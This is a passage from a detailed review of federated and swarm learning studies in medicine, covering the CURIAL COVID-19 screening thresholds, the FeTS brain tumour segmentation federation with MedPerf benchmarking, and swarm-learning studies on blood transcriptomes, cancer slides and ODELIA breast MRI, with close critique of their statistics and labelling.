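The network produces a score between 0 and 1, so each hospital needs a decision threshold. Soltan and colleagues use "calibration" to mean setting this threshold, but they do not report calibration in the usual sense for the federated model.

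After each round, each training hospital found the threshold at which its locally trained model caught 85% of the infected patients in the held-back fifth of its data, and sent that threshold to the server along with its parameters. To evaluate the global model, Oxford and Portsmouth used their own thresholds. Bedfordshire had no training data, so it received the plain average of the other three.

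A new hospital that uses the average of other hospitals' thresholds will not necessarily get their average sensitivity. Suppose the three hospitals needed thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 to catch 85% of their infected patients. At the average threshold of 0.15, a new hospital whose patients resembled those at the first would miss many more infections than intended, and one whose patients resembled those at the third would isolate many more uninfected patients than it had to. A new hospital could not tell which it resembled without testing the model on its own infected patients, although the advantage of the method is that it can start using the model before it has any.

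The averaged threshold worked well at Bedfordshire, where the network had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 76.6%. At Oxford and Portsmouth, which used thresholds from their own patients, sensitivity was 80.8% and 77.2%, below the 85% target. Those thresholds came from the first wave and no longer fitted by the second. But Bedfordshire had only 145 infected patients, so the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 83.6% to 93.6%, and results from one hospital cannot show how often an averaged threshold would work elsewhere.

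The group's earlier results give reason for caution. In 2022, Soltan and colleagues set a CURIAL-Lab threshold on Oxford data to catch 90% of infections, then applied the same threshold at other hospitals. It caught 84.1% at Portsmouth and 74.3% at Bedfordshire. The hospitals' AUROCs were all between 0.858 and 0.881, so anyone looking only at AUROC would have expected similar performance everywhere. Bedfordshire used different PCR machines to confirm infections, which may explain some of the difference.

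Yang and colleagues measured how much a local threshold helps. When hospitals used each other's models unchanged, with thresholds meant to catch 85% of infections, the models caught an average of 67% at Portsmouth and 71% at Birmingham. Resetting only the threshold, using data from local patients, raised these figures to 79% and 88%. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, stayed the same. The models' ranking of patients carried over fairly well from one hospital to another, but the thresholds did not. This helps to reconcile the two papers' conclusions. Soltan and colleagues infer from the tiny effect of site tuning that the hospitals differ little, while Yang and colleagues call customisation for each site "crucial".

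### The same threshold when fewer patients are infected

Even at the same sensitivity and specificity, a positive result means less where fewer patients are infected, as with the sepsis model at MetroHealth. The share of positive results that are true, called the positive predictive value, depends on prevalence, the share of patients who are infected:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

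At Bedfordshire, 12.3% of patients were infected, and 34.9% of positive results were correct. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients at two lower prevalences, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity as at Bedfordshire.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% infected | 2% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected and flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Uninfected but flagged | 211 | 229 |
| Flags that are true | 30% | 7% |
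| Infected but cleared | 10 | 2 |
| Clearances that are correct | 98.5% | 99.7% |

The first hospital isolates two or three uninfected patients for each infected one it finds, and the second isolates about thirteen. With few single rooms, the second hospital might well prefer a higher threshold, even though it would miss more of its 20 infected patients. A hospital with many transplant patients might keep the lower threshold and accept isolating more uninfected patients. A server that averages thresholds has no information about rooms or transplant patients, so each hospital has to choose its own threshold.

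The two columns could also describe one hospital a few months apart. In Oxford's emergency department, prevalence among tested patients was down to 2.3% in the spring of 2021. A threshold that suited January would have produced mostly false alarms by April. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence falls, which is doubtful when vaccination and new variants are changing the illness at the same time.

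Supporters of CURIAL stress its negative predictive value most, meaning the share of cleared patients who are uninfected, since the test is meant to rule infection out. This value can be high even for a poor test when few patients are infected. If 2% of patients are infected, clearing everyone without a test is correct 98% of the time. Oxford's local network, with an AUROC of 0.574, had a negative predictive value of 91.5%, and clearing every patient there would have given 89.7%. To be useful, a test has to leave cleared patients with a much lower infection rate than patients overall. The federated network did this at Bedfordshire, where 12.3% of all patients but only 1.9% of those it cleared were infected.

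### The emergency department pilot and later use

A CURIAL model has run on patients as they arrived, but it was not the federated one. University of Oxford (2020) quoted a consultant who planned to validate the original test at the John Radcliffe Hospital and use it mainly to triage patients on arrival. Soltan and colleagues describe a pilot there from February to May 2021 that used CURIAL-Rapide, a model trained only on Oxford records. It needs only vital signs and a full blood count, which a machine in the department could measure in about ten minutes.

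This was a silent trial, meaning doctors did not see the test's predictions. The team enrolled 520 patients, of whom 436 had a PCR test and ten were positive. The test's results were ready a median of 45 minutes after arrival, compared with 61 minutes for a lateral flow test and more than seven and a half hours for PCR. The speed is well established, but the sensitivity of 87.5% is uncertain because it appears to rest on detecting seven out of eight infected patients, and its confidence interval runs from 53% to 98%. Only 11.9% of positive results were correct, which is expected when prevalence is so low.

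The pilot also compared the model with the first doctor to see each patient. Doctors sent 53 patients to the area for suspected COVID-19 who then tested negative, and CURIAL-Rapide had correctly cleared 31 of them. Soltan and colleagues present clearing such patients as a way to reduce strain on the hospital. But the model had about 52 false alarms of its own, based on its published rates, which is about as many as the doctors had. If it wrongly flagged the other 22 of the doctors' 53 patients, it must also have flagged about 30 uninfected patients whom the doctors had not suspected. Replacing the doctors' judgement with the model's would have changed which patients waited in isolation but would have had little effect on the total number.

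Combining the model with another test looks more promising. In a retrospective analysis of 3,207 admissions at Oxford, lateral flow tests alone caught 56.9% of infections. Treating patients as suspected cases if either the lateral flow test or CURIAL-Lab was positive caught 85.6%, but also produced more false alarms.

After the pilot, the team sought funding from NHSX, then the health service's digital unit, Lovell reported in *New AI technology screens for COVID faster than lateral flow tests*. There is no public sign that any CURIAL model went on to guide care. When the federated study appeared in January 2024, NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre wrote that the model generalised well across sites, "making it safe and effective to use". The study cannot support that claim, because nobody had run the federated model on arriving patients, even with its results hidden from clinicians, or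 examined what happens to someone it wrongly clears. David Eyre, who co-wrote the study, said in the same announcement that the team aimed to have similar tools in NHS use "in the near future".

More than a year later, Soltan (2025), in *Scalable and low-cost federated learning in the NHS using micro-computing*, still described the work as a pilot in four hospital groups. Related research has continued in Vietnam, where *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* proposes a similar screening tool for a hospital with slow PCR testing. In the NHS, Digital Health's *Open source platform launched to scale health AI innovation* (2026) reports the launch of FLIP, a separate platform that lets hospitals train models on their own records and optionally join a federation.

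## FeTS: brain tumour scans from 71 sites, and testing a model where the data stay

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative trains models to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, on MRI scans. The cancer is rare, affecting about 3 people in 100,000. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes the main federation, which ran from a server at the University of Pennsylvania.

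EXAM and CURIAL took their labels from existing hospital records, but FeTS needed experts at each hospital to outline every tumour, and the organisers could not normally look at the scans to check the outlines. The initiative later used federated evaluation for testing, in which hospitals run a finished model on their own scans and send back only the results.

### Three regions and an overlap score

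Each patient had four kinds of MRI scan, including one taken after an injection of contrast agent. The model uses these scans to outline three nested regions. The enhancing tumour is tissue that brightens with contrast because the cancer has damaged the barrier between blood and brain. The tumour core also includes dead tissue, and is the part surgeons usually remove. The whole tumour also includes the surrounding swelling and infiltrated brain, which matters for radiotherapy.

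The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap. If A is the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that the model marks and B is the set the expert marks, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If each outline contains 10,000 voxels and they share 8,000, the score is 0.8.

The Dice score depends heavily on tumour size. If a model draws a round tumour 1 mm too large on every side, Dice is 0.93 for a tumour 4 cm across but 0.73 for one 1 cm across. Dice can also be high despite a serious mistake. A model that outlines a 40 ml tumour core perfectly but leaves out a separate 1 ml spot scores 0.99.

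### From a public model to the full federation

The starting model came from BraTS, a long-running brain tumour segmentation competition with public scans. Pati's team removed the BraTS cases contributed by any hospital joining the federation, so that no patient could be in both the public data and a hospital's own. A preliminary federation then tested the software and network connections before the remaining hospitals joined.

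| Stage | Patients | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Public starting model | 231 | 16 |
| Preliminary federation | 2,471 | 35 |
| Full federation | 6,314 | 71 |

The totals of 71 sites and 6,314 patients include patients whose scans were never used for training. Six sites, with 590 patients, provided data only for external validation. Another 16 supplied the public scans, which joined the federation as a single dataset. The remaining 49 sites trained the model on their own patients' scans, and each held back a fifth of its cases for internal tests. The final model was therefore trained on scans from about 4,600 patients.

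In each round, every site trained the model for one pass through its scans, and the server combined the results by federated averaging. Training stopped after 73 rounds, with no meaningful change since round 42.

| | Enhancing tumour | Tumour core | Whole tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Dice on the sites' held-back cases | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Gain on those cases | 27% | 33% | 16% |
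| Gain at the six unseen sites | 15% | 27% | 16% |

These appear to be relative gains. If so, the final scores on the held-back cases were about 0.80, 0.82 and 0.87. The paper's abstract gives the whole-tumour gain as 23%, which matches neither result. The 2023 *Author Correction* changes only the spelling of an author's name.

The results from the unseen sites are the better evidence. The gains there are fairly close to those at the participating sites, except for the enhancing tumour, where the gain is little more than half as large. Of the 590 patients at the unseen sites, 362 came from a multi-centre clinical trial, so the group is more varied than patients from six ordinary hospitals would be. But the team kept only trial patients with all four scans and acceptable image quality, and a hospital cannot select its patients that way.

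### What the later hospitals added

A model trained on 231 patients is a weak baseline. Pati and colleagues also compared the final model with the preliminary one on 154 patients from unseen sites. The final model was not significantly better for any tumour region, although it had trained on more than twice as many cases.

Pati and colleagues then had each of the four largest hospitals, which together held about a third of the data, train its own model from the public starting point, and averaged the four models' outputs. The federated model was again not significantly better, although they conclude from the comparison that even large sites can benefit from collaboration. A test on 154 patients could miss a small real improvement. A large hospital deciding whether to join would learn more from a comparison with its own model alone, which the paper does not report.

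The preliminary model may have had little room to improve, because its errors were already within the range by which experts disagree. Pati and colleagues put that disagreement at 28% between experts and 20% when the same expert repeats the task. Beyond that point, a higher Dice score may only mean that the model matches one person's habits more closely.

Like EXAM, FeTS had no pooled model for comparison. The evidence that federation reduces accuracy only slightly comes from simulations with public data. Shi, Li and Cai (2026) report in *Federated learning in cancer imaging* that a federated model in one simulation reached 99% of the pooled model's performance. Most of the brain tumour segmentation studies they review also use BraTS scans. FeTS is unusual because it dealt with real hospitals' networks and labels.

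### Faulty labels at Site 48

To make the labels, each hospital ran software that drafted tumour outlines using three existing models trained on BraTS data. Neuroradiology experts then corrected the drafts, following a written protocol with pictures of common mistakes. The same software converted the scans to a common format, aligned them to a standard brain and removed the skull from the images.

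During training, the organisers could see only the scores each site reported after testing the shared model on its held-back cases every round. When a mistake pulled down the score for the whole federation, the team investigated and could correct it while training continued. They found smaller problems only after training, when they looked for individual sites with unusually low scores.

Site 48 was one of them. Its scores were unstable and well below the federation's average, and the model did not seem to be learning from its data. A small sample of cases that the site had shared contained plainly wrong outlines.

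Pati and colleagues describe this as evidence that federated learning is robust to poor data. But they acknowledge that Site 48 had only 46 patients, less than 1% of the total, so federated averaging gave it almost no influence. The same errors at one of the largest hospitals could have done much more damage. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much better the model would have been without the faulty data.

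A low score could mean that the labels are wrong, that the alignment failed, or that the hospital has unusual patients on whom the model really performs badly. Somebody has to look at the scans to tell which. Deliberate corruption would be even harder to find, since an attacker could try to keep the reported scores normal.

Pati and colleagues suggest that each hospital run software that warns staff when a score falls too low. The hospital's own experts could then examine the images without sending them anywhere.

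### Emails, firewalls and a detour through cloud storage

Before a hospital could join, its security staff interviewed the organisers and reviewed the source code. The hospital then had to name a technical lead, find a suitable computer, test the whole process and prepare its scans. Pati and colleagues list among the main difficulties the volume of emails and calls, and the stoppages while they traced faults that were harming the shared model. They warn that this amount of work will remain "a huge roadblock" without better tools.

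The problem persists with more recent software. Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*, trained a model at only two centres, Utrecht and Heidelberg, to outline healthy organs on children's CT scans so that radiotherapy can spare them. The study used 310 scans from 272 children.

Firewalls prevented Heidelberg's computer from connecting to the server in Utrecht, so Heidelberg uploaded its model to a cloud storage service called SURFdrive. A stand-in program inside Utrecht's network downloaded the file and passed it to the server, then sent the new shared model back by the same route. Once this workaround was running, the transfers took less than 3% of the training time. But it added another system that the hospitals had to secure, and the cloud service held copies of the model updates.

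The shared model was slightly more accurate than the local models, with a Dice score 0.003 to 0.007 higher when averaged across both centres' test scans. Among 16 children with one kidney, it drew a non-existent second kidney in two, compared with three for Utrecht's model and ten for Heidelberg's. But the shared model completely missed the left kidney in three Heidelberg scans, from one child whose kidney lay near the hip and another whose kidney was very small. If a clinician did not notice the omission, the treatment plan would not protect that kidney.

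### How MedPerf sends a model to the data

Finding such failures before a model is in use requires testing it on patients from many hospitals. MedPerf is an open platform for doing this without collecting the scans in one place. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the process.

1. A committee defines the clinical task, the eligible patients, the labelling method and the scores. It supplies the necessary code in containers, which are software packages meant to run the same way on different computers.
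2. Each hospital labels its own cases and runs the data-preparation container, which puts them in a common format and checks for corrupted files. With the hospital's consent, it also sends summary statistics to the MedPerf server.
3. Developers put their finished models into containers and register them.
4. The hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own cases. Another container compares the output with the hospital's labels and calculates the scores.
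5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them.

Federated testing exposes much less about patients than federated training does. A few scores contain far less information than millions of model parameters, and the hospital can disconnect from the network while the model runs. The developer takes on more of the risk, because the model goes to every test site, where someone could copy it or try to extract its training data.

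The approval in step 5 protects the hospital but also lets it withhold an embarrassing result. Readers of a benchmark therefore need to know how many sites ran the test without reporting their results.

### The same 41 models at 32 institutions

The largest test of this approach is the FeTS Challenge, a competition held in 2021 and 2022. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 results for 41 models, tested on 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. Developers had trained the models on pooled BraTS scans, so only the testing was federated. Twenty-four of the institutions had contributed no training data.

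The best models had similar Dice scores at any one institution, but the same model's score varied much more between institutions. The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions, compared with about 0.83 for agreement between two experts outlining the same tumour. But at several institutions, most models did noticeably worse, especially on the tumour core and the enhancing tumour.

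Even where the median was high, the top model failed badly on some patients, including some at hospitals that had supplied training data. It sometimes labelled a bright area caused by another disease as swelling from the tumour. It also missed small enhancing spots separate from the main tumour, and in some patients it marked seemingly random areas as dead tissue.

An average hides such cases. If a model scores 0.93 on 95 patients and 0.10 on the other five, its mean is 0.89 and its median is 0.93. A model that scores 0.89 on every patient has the same mean and a lower median, but most surgeons would probably prefer it.

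Zenk and colleagues ranked the models separately at each institution, using Dice and a measure of the distance between the outlines. They then averaged the ranks so that a large hospital could not decide the winner. This method is fair to small hospitals, but it discards the size of the differences between models' scores. A model can also rank first at a hospital where every model performs poorly. Because the top models were so close, small differences could change their order.

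The ranking also leaves out four institutions where technical faults prevented many of the models from running. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the usual container software, so the organisers had to convert the models to another format. Some of the converted models would not run on certain graphics cards. Setting up all the sites took several weeks, whereas running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a reference computer with one graphics card.

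The challenge had a separate contest for federated training methods, which simulated the hospitals on a single computer. The winning team trained on only the six largest simulated sites. This made sense in a contest judged on speed and accuracy, but in a real federation it would leave the small hospitals out of training. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025) reports a later round of this contest, in which the best method had Dice scores of 0.73 to 0.76. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* quotes those scores in its entry on the FeTS software, but they are not results for the model from the 71-site study.

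### When the reference outline is wrong

A Dice score measures agreement with the expert's outline, whether or not the outline is right. After the challenge, 16 of the institutions were able to share scans from 1,201 test patients, and one organiser inspected them. The labels or images had major errors in 125 cases, or 10.4%. Some outlines were empty or crudely drawn, some scans were duplicates, and in others the alignment or skull removal had failed. Zenk's team excluded these cases from the final results but could not do the same check at the other 16 institutions.

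Zenk and colleagues sorted the cases by how well a leading model agreed with the expert's outline. The fifth with the lowest agreement contained 54.4% of the major errors, or about 68 errors in 240 cases. A hospital could run this check itself and have an expert re-examine the cases with the lowest agreement, without any scan leaving the building.

It would still miss nearly half the errors. More than two-thirds of the low-scoring cases had no major labelling error, so many were probably failures of the model. A hospital that deleted its low-scoring cases as bad data would remove those failures from the test and make the model look better than it is.

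A model's errors are harder to find when the expert labels contain them too, because they don't lower its score. Blood can look bright on the same scans as enhancing tumour, and the organiser found 43 test cases with blood labelled as tumour. The training data contain the same mistake, and a model that has learned it will match the faulty labels and score higher on these cases than a model that correctly leaves the blood out.

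This concern is greater because hospitals drafted their labels with models trained on BraTS scans, and all the models under test were trained on BraTS scans too. One of the drafting methods, nnU-Net, is also the basis of most of the highest-ranked models. If an expert accepted a draft with few changes, the test partly measured agreement between related models. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

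Imperfect labels may be less of a concern for training. Pati and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 20 neuroradiologists, without knowing which outlines were which, rated a model's outlines higher on average than those of the trained operators who had labelled such scans. A model can average out random errors by many annotators, but not a mistake that most of them make.

The strength of evidence from a federated evaluation therefore depends on who is reading it. A hospital can open its own worst cases and decide whether the model or the label is wrong, so the test gives it strong local evidence, and it could repeat the test after the model is in use. A regulator who sees only the scores has to trust the labels. If a model scores 0.90 at one hospital and 0.75 at another, the regulator cannot tell whether the second has harder patients, older scanners or a careless annotator. Comparing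 two models at the same hospital is safer because both are scored against the same labels, although errors in those labels can still favour one model.

MLCommons, the non-profit consortium behind MedPerf, is considering several remedies. Pretrained models could check the annotations, organisers could measure each annotator's expertise, or a central group of experts could label scans remotely at every hospital. Central labelling would make the outlines more consistent, but it would let outsiders view patients' scans, which some hospitals joined a federation to avoid. Every hospital's annotator could instead outline the same few public scans, which would be less intrusive. This would reveal differences in skill and habit, but not mistakes in the annotations of each hospital's own scans.

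### Accurate outlines and patient care

The FeTS model does not diagnose cancer. Every patient in the study had a tumour that looked like glioblastoma, so the results don't show whether the model can distinguish glioblastoma from another disease or recognise a healthy brain.

No clinician in the study used the outlines to treat a patient, and all the scans were old. Pati and colleagues released the models publicly and call them "clinically deployable", by which they mainly mean that the software runs on ordinary hospital computers. They also argue that better outlines could help in planning surgery and radiotherapy, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

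A higher Dice score might make no difference to treatment. Radiotherapy planners usually add a margin around the visible tumour, which may cover an error of a millimetre in the outline. Missing a second tumour, however, could leave part of the cancer untreated. A trial could measure how long clinicians spend correcting the outlines and how often the corrections change the treatment plan. Differences in tumour control, side effects or survival would take longer to measure.

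A successor study, FeTS 2.0, is closer to a clinical question. Its documentation, *FL PoST*, comes from RANO, an international group that develops standards for judging response to brain tumour treatment, and describes a federation for patients who have already been treated. Doctors scan these patients repeatedly to see whether the tumour is growing. The task is harder than outlining an untreated tumour because what remains after surgery is often small and fragmented, and Dice scores fall fastest for small regions. According to MLCommons, 51 institutions had registered data by August 2024, and each had typically assigned its own expert to label the data.

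## Swarm learning: from blood tests to cancer slides and breast scans

In the EXAM, CURIAL and FeTS federations, one organisation ran a server that received every site's update and sent back the average. In swarm learning, the sites take turns doing this. Researchers at the German Center for Neurodegenerative Diseases in Bonn developed the method with the computer company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and described it in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues, 2021).

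They object to a server mainly because it concentrates power in whoever runs it and makes the network more fragile. They also make the bolder claim that swarm learning "completely fulfils local confidentiality regulations by design".

Most of the medical evidence on swarm learning comes from experiments run on researchers' own computers. The main exception is a breast MRI study in which hospitals in Zurich and Cambridge trained a model on their own premises. Every test of accuracy so far has been retrospective.

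### One round without a permanent server

Each site runs a node, a computer that holds the site's data and the training software. Training follows the steps below, and each site completes step 1 only once.

1. The site enrols through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that applies rules set in advance. The blockchain is permissioned, meaning that only authorised members can use it. The site then obtains the current model.
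2. Each node trains the model on its own records until it reaches a synchronisation point, such as a set number of batches.
3. Nodes that finish early wait for the others.
4. The network elects one node as leader for this merge.
5. The leader combines all the nodes' parameters, usually by averaging them.
6. Every node receives the merged parameters and continues training from them. The next merge can have a different leader.

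The leader does the same calculation as a server would, so a swarm and a server-based federation that use the same data, weights and merge points should produce the same model. When a swarm-trained model beats a local one, the gain comes from training on more hospitals' patients, which any form of federated learning allows. The blockchain and leader election change who controls the process but do not make the model more accurate.

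In most of their experiments, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues used a plain average, which counts every node equally however few patients it has. In the earlier example of three hospitals with parameter values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.5, compared with 0.68 when weighted by patient numbers. Equal weighting fits the idea of a network of peers, but it gives a hospital with 1,000 patients as much influence as one with 6,000. Mistakes in the smaller hospital's labels therefore affect the model more than they would if hospitals were weighted by patient numbers. The later cancer studies mostly weighted each site by its amount of data.

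### What the ledger records, and who supplies the software

A blockchain is a log that several members keep copies of, which makes it hard to change an old entry unnoticed. Saldanha, Quirke and colleagues (2022), in *Swarm learning for decentralized artificial intelligence in cancer histopathology*, used HPE's software with an Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain's smart contracts select the leader for each merge and track the state of the shared model. The log holds metadata about each synchronisation. Patient records stay at the sites, and the model's parameters travel between the nodes.

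Such a log can show that a hospital took part in the fortieth merge, but not whether its scans were labelled correctly or its patients resembled those at other hospitals. The FeTS team had to look at sample cases to find the bad outlines at Site 48, and a blockchain would not have removed that need. Debate began in 2026 over whether the log eases the wider problem that nobody can inspect all the training data.

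Somebody also has to supply and administer the software. HPE's version has four parts, which handle the training, the communication between nodes, the members' identities and HPE's licences. The code repository *swarm learning hpe*, from the research group behind the main cancer studies, includes a set-up script that needs the address of a "sentinel" machine, so at least one computer seems to have a special role in starting the network.

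Saldanha, Muti and colleagues (2022), in *Direct prediction of genetic aberrations from pathology images in gastric cancer*, list NVIDIA FLARE and PySyft as open-source packages that developers could adapt instead. They warn that none of the options is easy to install and all need "considerable expertise".

### Blood tests on two servers

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested swarm learning on four diagnostic tasks. Three used blood transcriptomes, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a blood sample. The team assembled more than 16,400 of these from 127 studies. The fourth task used 95,831 chest X-rays from a public collection.

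Each node was a software container on one of two HPE servers, not a hospital, and the team divided the data among the nodes. Most experiments used three training nodes and a separate test node, but one used 32 training nodes. *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* (Tajabadi, Martin and Heider, 2024) also describes the network as a simulation. In one COVID-19 experiment, six medical centres "teamed up", in the paper's words, but their data were on the same two servers.

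The team ran 62 scenarios and repeated most of them many times with different random splits.

| Task | How the team divided the data | Swarm model against single nodes | Swarm model against pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | Uneven numbers of cases; in some scenarios, a different study or laboratory method at each node | Better | Slightly worse or equal |
| Tuberculosis | Even numbers, then fewer patients or more nodes | Better | Equal or slightly better |
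| COVID-19 | Very few cases at some nodes; later, one medical centre per node | Better in most scenarios | Equal where compared |
| Findings on chest X-rays | Different mixes of disease at each node | Better | Not reported in the main text |

In one tuberculosis experiment, the team divided the data from three nodes among six smaller ones. Each local model became less accurate, but the swarm model did not. In the COVID-19 experiment with one centre per node, a model trained at one centre failed on samples from the others, while the swarm model succeeded. The swarm model also worked on samples from a fourth centre after training on three.

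The data were tidier than real hospitals' data would be. The team processed the raw gene measurements with one set of software. For tuberculosis and COVID-19, it also replaced each gene's values with ranks calculated across all the samples in a dataset, which it could do because the simulation had all the samples in one place. A real hospital could rank only its own patients, so the same rank would mean different things at different hospitals. A middling rank would be typical of an infected patient at a hospital where nine in ten patients have COVID-19, but of an uninfected patient where only one in ten has it.

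In some scenarios, the team also adjusted the swarm's settings to improve its results, for example by giving more weight to nodes with more tuberculosis cases. A comparison with local models is less fair if only the swarm is tuned this way.

### Cancer slides on separate computers

The next studies put each dataset on its own physical computer. Their models use ordinary stained slides of tumour tissue to predict molecular features that normally require a separate laboratory test to detect. One of these is microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair that makes a tumour more likely to respond to immunotherapy. A sensitive enough model could screen slides first, so fewer patients would need the laboratory test.

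For colorectal cancer, Saldanha, Quirke and colleagues trained models on three research collections covering 3,741 patients. The German collection already combined patients from more than 20 hospitals, so each node represented a research collection rather than a single hospital. The team then tested the models on slides from QUASAR, a British chemotherapy trial. The models predicted microsatellite instability (MSI) and mutations in BRAF, a gene that affects prognosis and treatment.

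| AUROC in QUASAR | BRAF mutation | MSI |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland model | 0.736 | 0.788 |
| German model | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Model from a mostly US collection | 0.707 | 0.764 |
| Pooled model | 0.757 | 0.831 |
| Swarm model, weighted | 0.774 | 0.833 |

One sentence in the paper reverses the last column's German and swarm values, giving 0.833 for the German model. This is almost certainly a slip, because a later sentence gives 0.833 for the swarm model and the paper's significance tests make sense only with the order shown here. The German model's result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.088, so its average of 0.740 is weak evidence of what a well-trained local model could do.

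The gastric cancer study used collections from Bern, Leeds and Munich for training and 443 mostly American patients for testing. Besides MSI, it predicted whether the tumour carried Epstein–Barr virus, which is also linked to a better response to immunotherapy.

| AUROC on the external patients | MSI | Epstein–Barr virus |
|---|---|---|
| Bern model | 0.757 | 0.758 |
| Leeds model | 0.558 | 0.667 |
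| Munich model | 0.784 | 0.781 |
| Pooled model | 0.820 | 0.845 |
| Swarm model | 0.809 | 0.837 |

In these external tests, the swarm model came within about one percentage point of the pooled one. A hospital in Munich would have gained two or three points on MSI and five or six on the virus by joining. The virus result rests on only 30 positive patients. Leeds had the most patients and the worst local models, so a site's size alone is a poor guide to how useful its data are.

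Both studies conclude that swarm and pooled models perform about equally, because the differences between them were mostly not statistically significant. The tests compare three or five training runs on the same patients, so they measure how much results vary between runs but not how much they would change with other patients. With so few runs, the tests could also miss a real difference.

The gap between the swarm and pooled models was wider with fewer patients. With 100 patients from each gastric collection, the swarm model had an AUROC of 0.661 for the virus, against 0.766 for the pooled model. In colorectal cancer, the pooled model did better at predicting MSI with 200 patients or fewer per collection. These results matter more than those with thousands of patients, because small datasets are the reason hospitals want to collaborate.

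Rare categories may lose the most accuracy with swarm learning. In *SwarmMAP*, Saldanha, Goepp and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify cell types from gene activity, a laboratory task rather than a diagnosis. On average, the swarm models matched models trained on combined data. But the combined-data model correctly identified one rare type of lung cell 82% of the time, compared with less than 10% for swarm learning. In a diagnostic model, the rare category might be an uncommon cancer. Training also took more than four times as long, mainly because the nodes had to exchange parameters and wait for each other.

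The colorectal paper calls for better performance before clinical use. It leaves installation in hospitals to future work, which it predicts would take "substantial practical efforts".

### ODELIA's breast scans in Zurich and Cambridge

ODELIA, a European Union project with 12 partners in eight countries, took up that work. It began in January 2023 and was due to run for five years, according to the European Society of Radiology's *New Research Project ODELIA Launches to Revolutionise Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. It aimed to build the first open-source software for swarm learning and use it to detect breast cancer, as described in *Swarm learning software for AI-powered cancer screening* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results.

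The project focuses on MRI because newer guidelines recommend it for women with very dense breasts, and there are too few specialists to read all those scans. *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection in magnetic resonance imaging* (Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main result. The model examines one breast at a time and estimates whether it contains cancer. It learned from a single label per breast, so radiologists did not have to outline the tumours.

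University Hospital Zurich trained on data from 272 patients and Cambridge on data from 302, each on a computer at its own site. The third node, in Dresden, held public scans of 651 patients from Duke Hospital in the United States. Only two of the three nodes therefore contributed private hospital data, and more than half the patients came from the public dataset.

The team tested the models on 422 patients from Aachen and 144 from Athens, neither of which took part in training.

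| AUROC | Aachen | Athens |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the Duke scans | 0.743 | 0.729 |
| Zurich model | 0.538 | 0.520 |
| Cambridge model | 0.703 | 0.673 |
| Swarm model | 0.807 | 0.821 |

Zurich's local model was barely better than chance, which is unsurprising for a very large network that started from random values and whose training data included only 69 patients with cancer. The Duke model is a fairer baseline, since any hospital could train it without joining a swarm. Adding Zurich and Cambridge raised the AUROC above that baseline by 6 points at Aachen and 9 at Athens. This is good evidence that Zurich's and Cambridge's private scans were useful, and it comes from tests at two hospitals in other countries.

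The team did not train a pooled model on the three datasets, so how keeping them apart affected performance is unknown. They compared swarm and pooled training only in a simulation that split the Duke scans among three computers in one laboratory. With the best type of network, the pooled model did better on other Duke patients (0.82 against 0.79), and the swarm model did better at Aachen (0.77 against 0.74). The team suggests that swarm models "may generalize better", but the differences are small and the comparison included only one external hospital, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

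At Aachen, the swarm model had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 81%. If 10 of every 1,000 breasts in a screening programme contained cancer, the model would flag about eight of those 10, miss two, and wrongly flag about 185 healthy breasts. These estimates may be optimistic, because most of the patients in the study already had a cancer diagnosis. Saldanha and colleagues acknowledge this and note that models trained on several thousand patients or more have done better.

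The published predictive values also need checking. The paper gives a positive predictive value of 56% for Aachen, where it lists 329 of 422 patients as having cancer. With that many cases, a test with this sensitivity and specificity should be right in about 94% of its positive results, or about 75% if one counts breasts instead of patients.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers ODELIA up to June 2024, describes the project's first working version of the software and a manual for installing it at hospitals. The breast study still used HPE's version.

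The project has also made a subset of its scans public, in *A European Multi-Center Breast Cancer MRI Dataset* (2025). *PRISM-Net* (2026) describes the subset as 741 examinations from six European centres. *PRISM-Net* used them to develop a new model without a swarm, and tested the model on patients from a Chinese military hospital. So at least some of the hospitals could share scans, given anonymisation and the necessary approvals. The public scans would also allow a comparison that the 2025 study lacked, between a swarm model and a pooled model on scans from several European hospitals.

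No published study has tested an ODELIA model on patients as they arrived. Technische Universität Dresden's trial registration, *A retrospective analysis of magnetic resonance imaging data for breast cancer screening*, describes an observational study of existing scans. Judging by the titles, the project's publication list in CORDIS's *Open Consortium for Decentralized Medical Artificial Intelligence* contained no newer swarm-training study as of mid-2026.

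### Melanoma slides from six German hospitals

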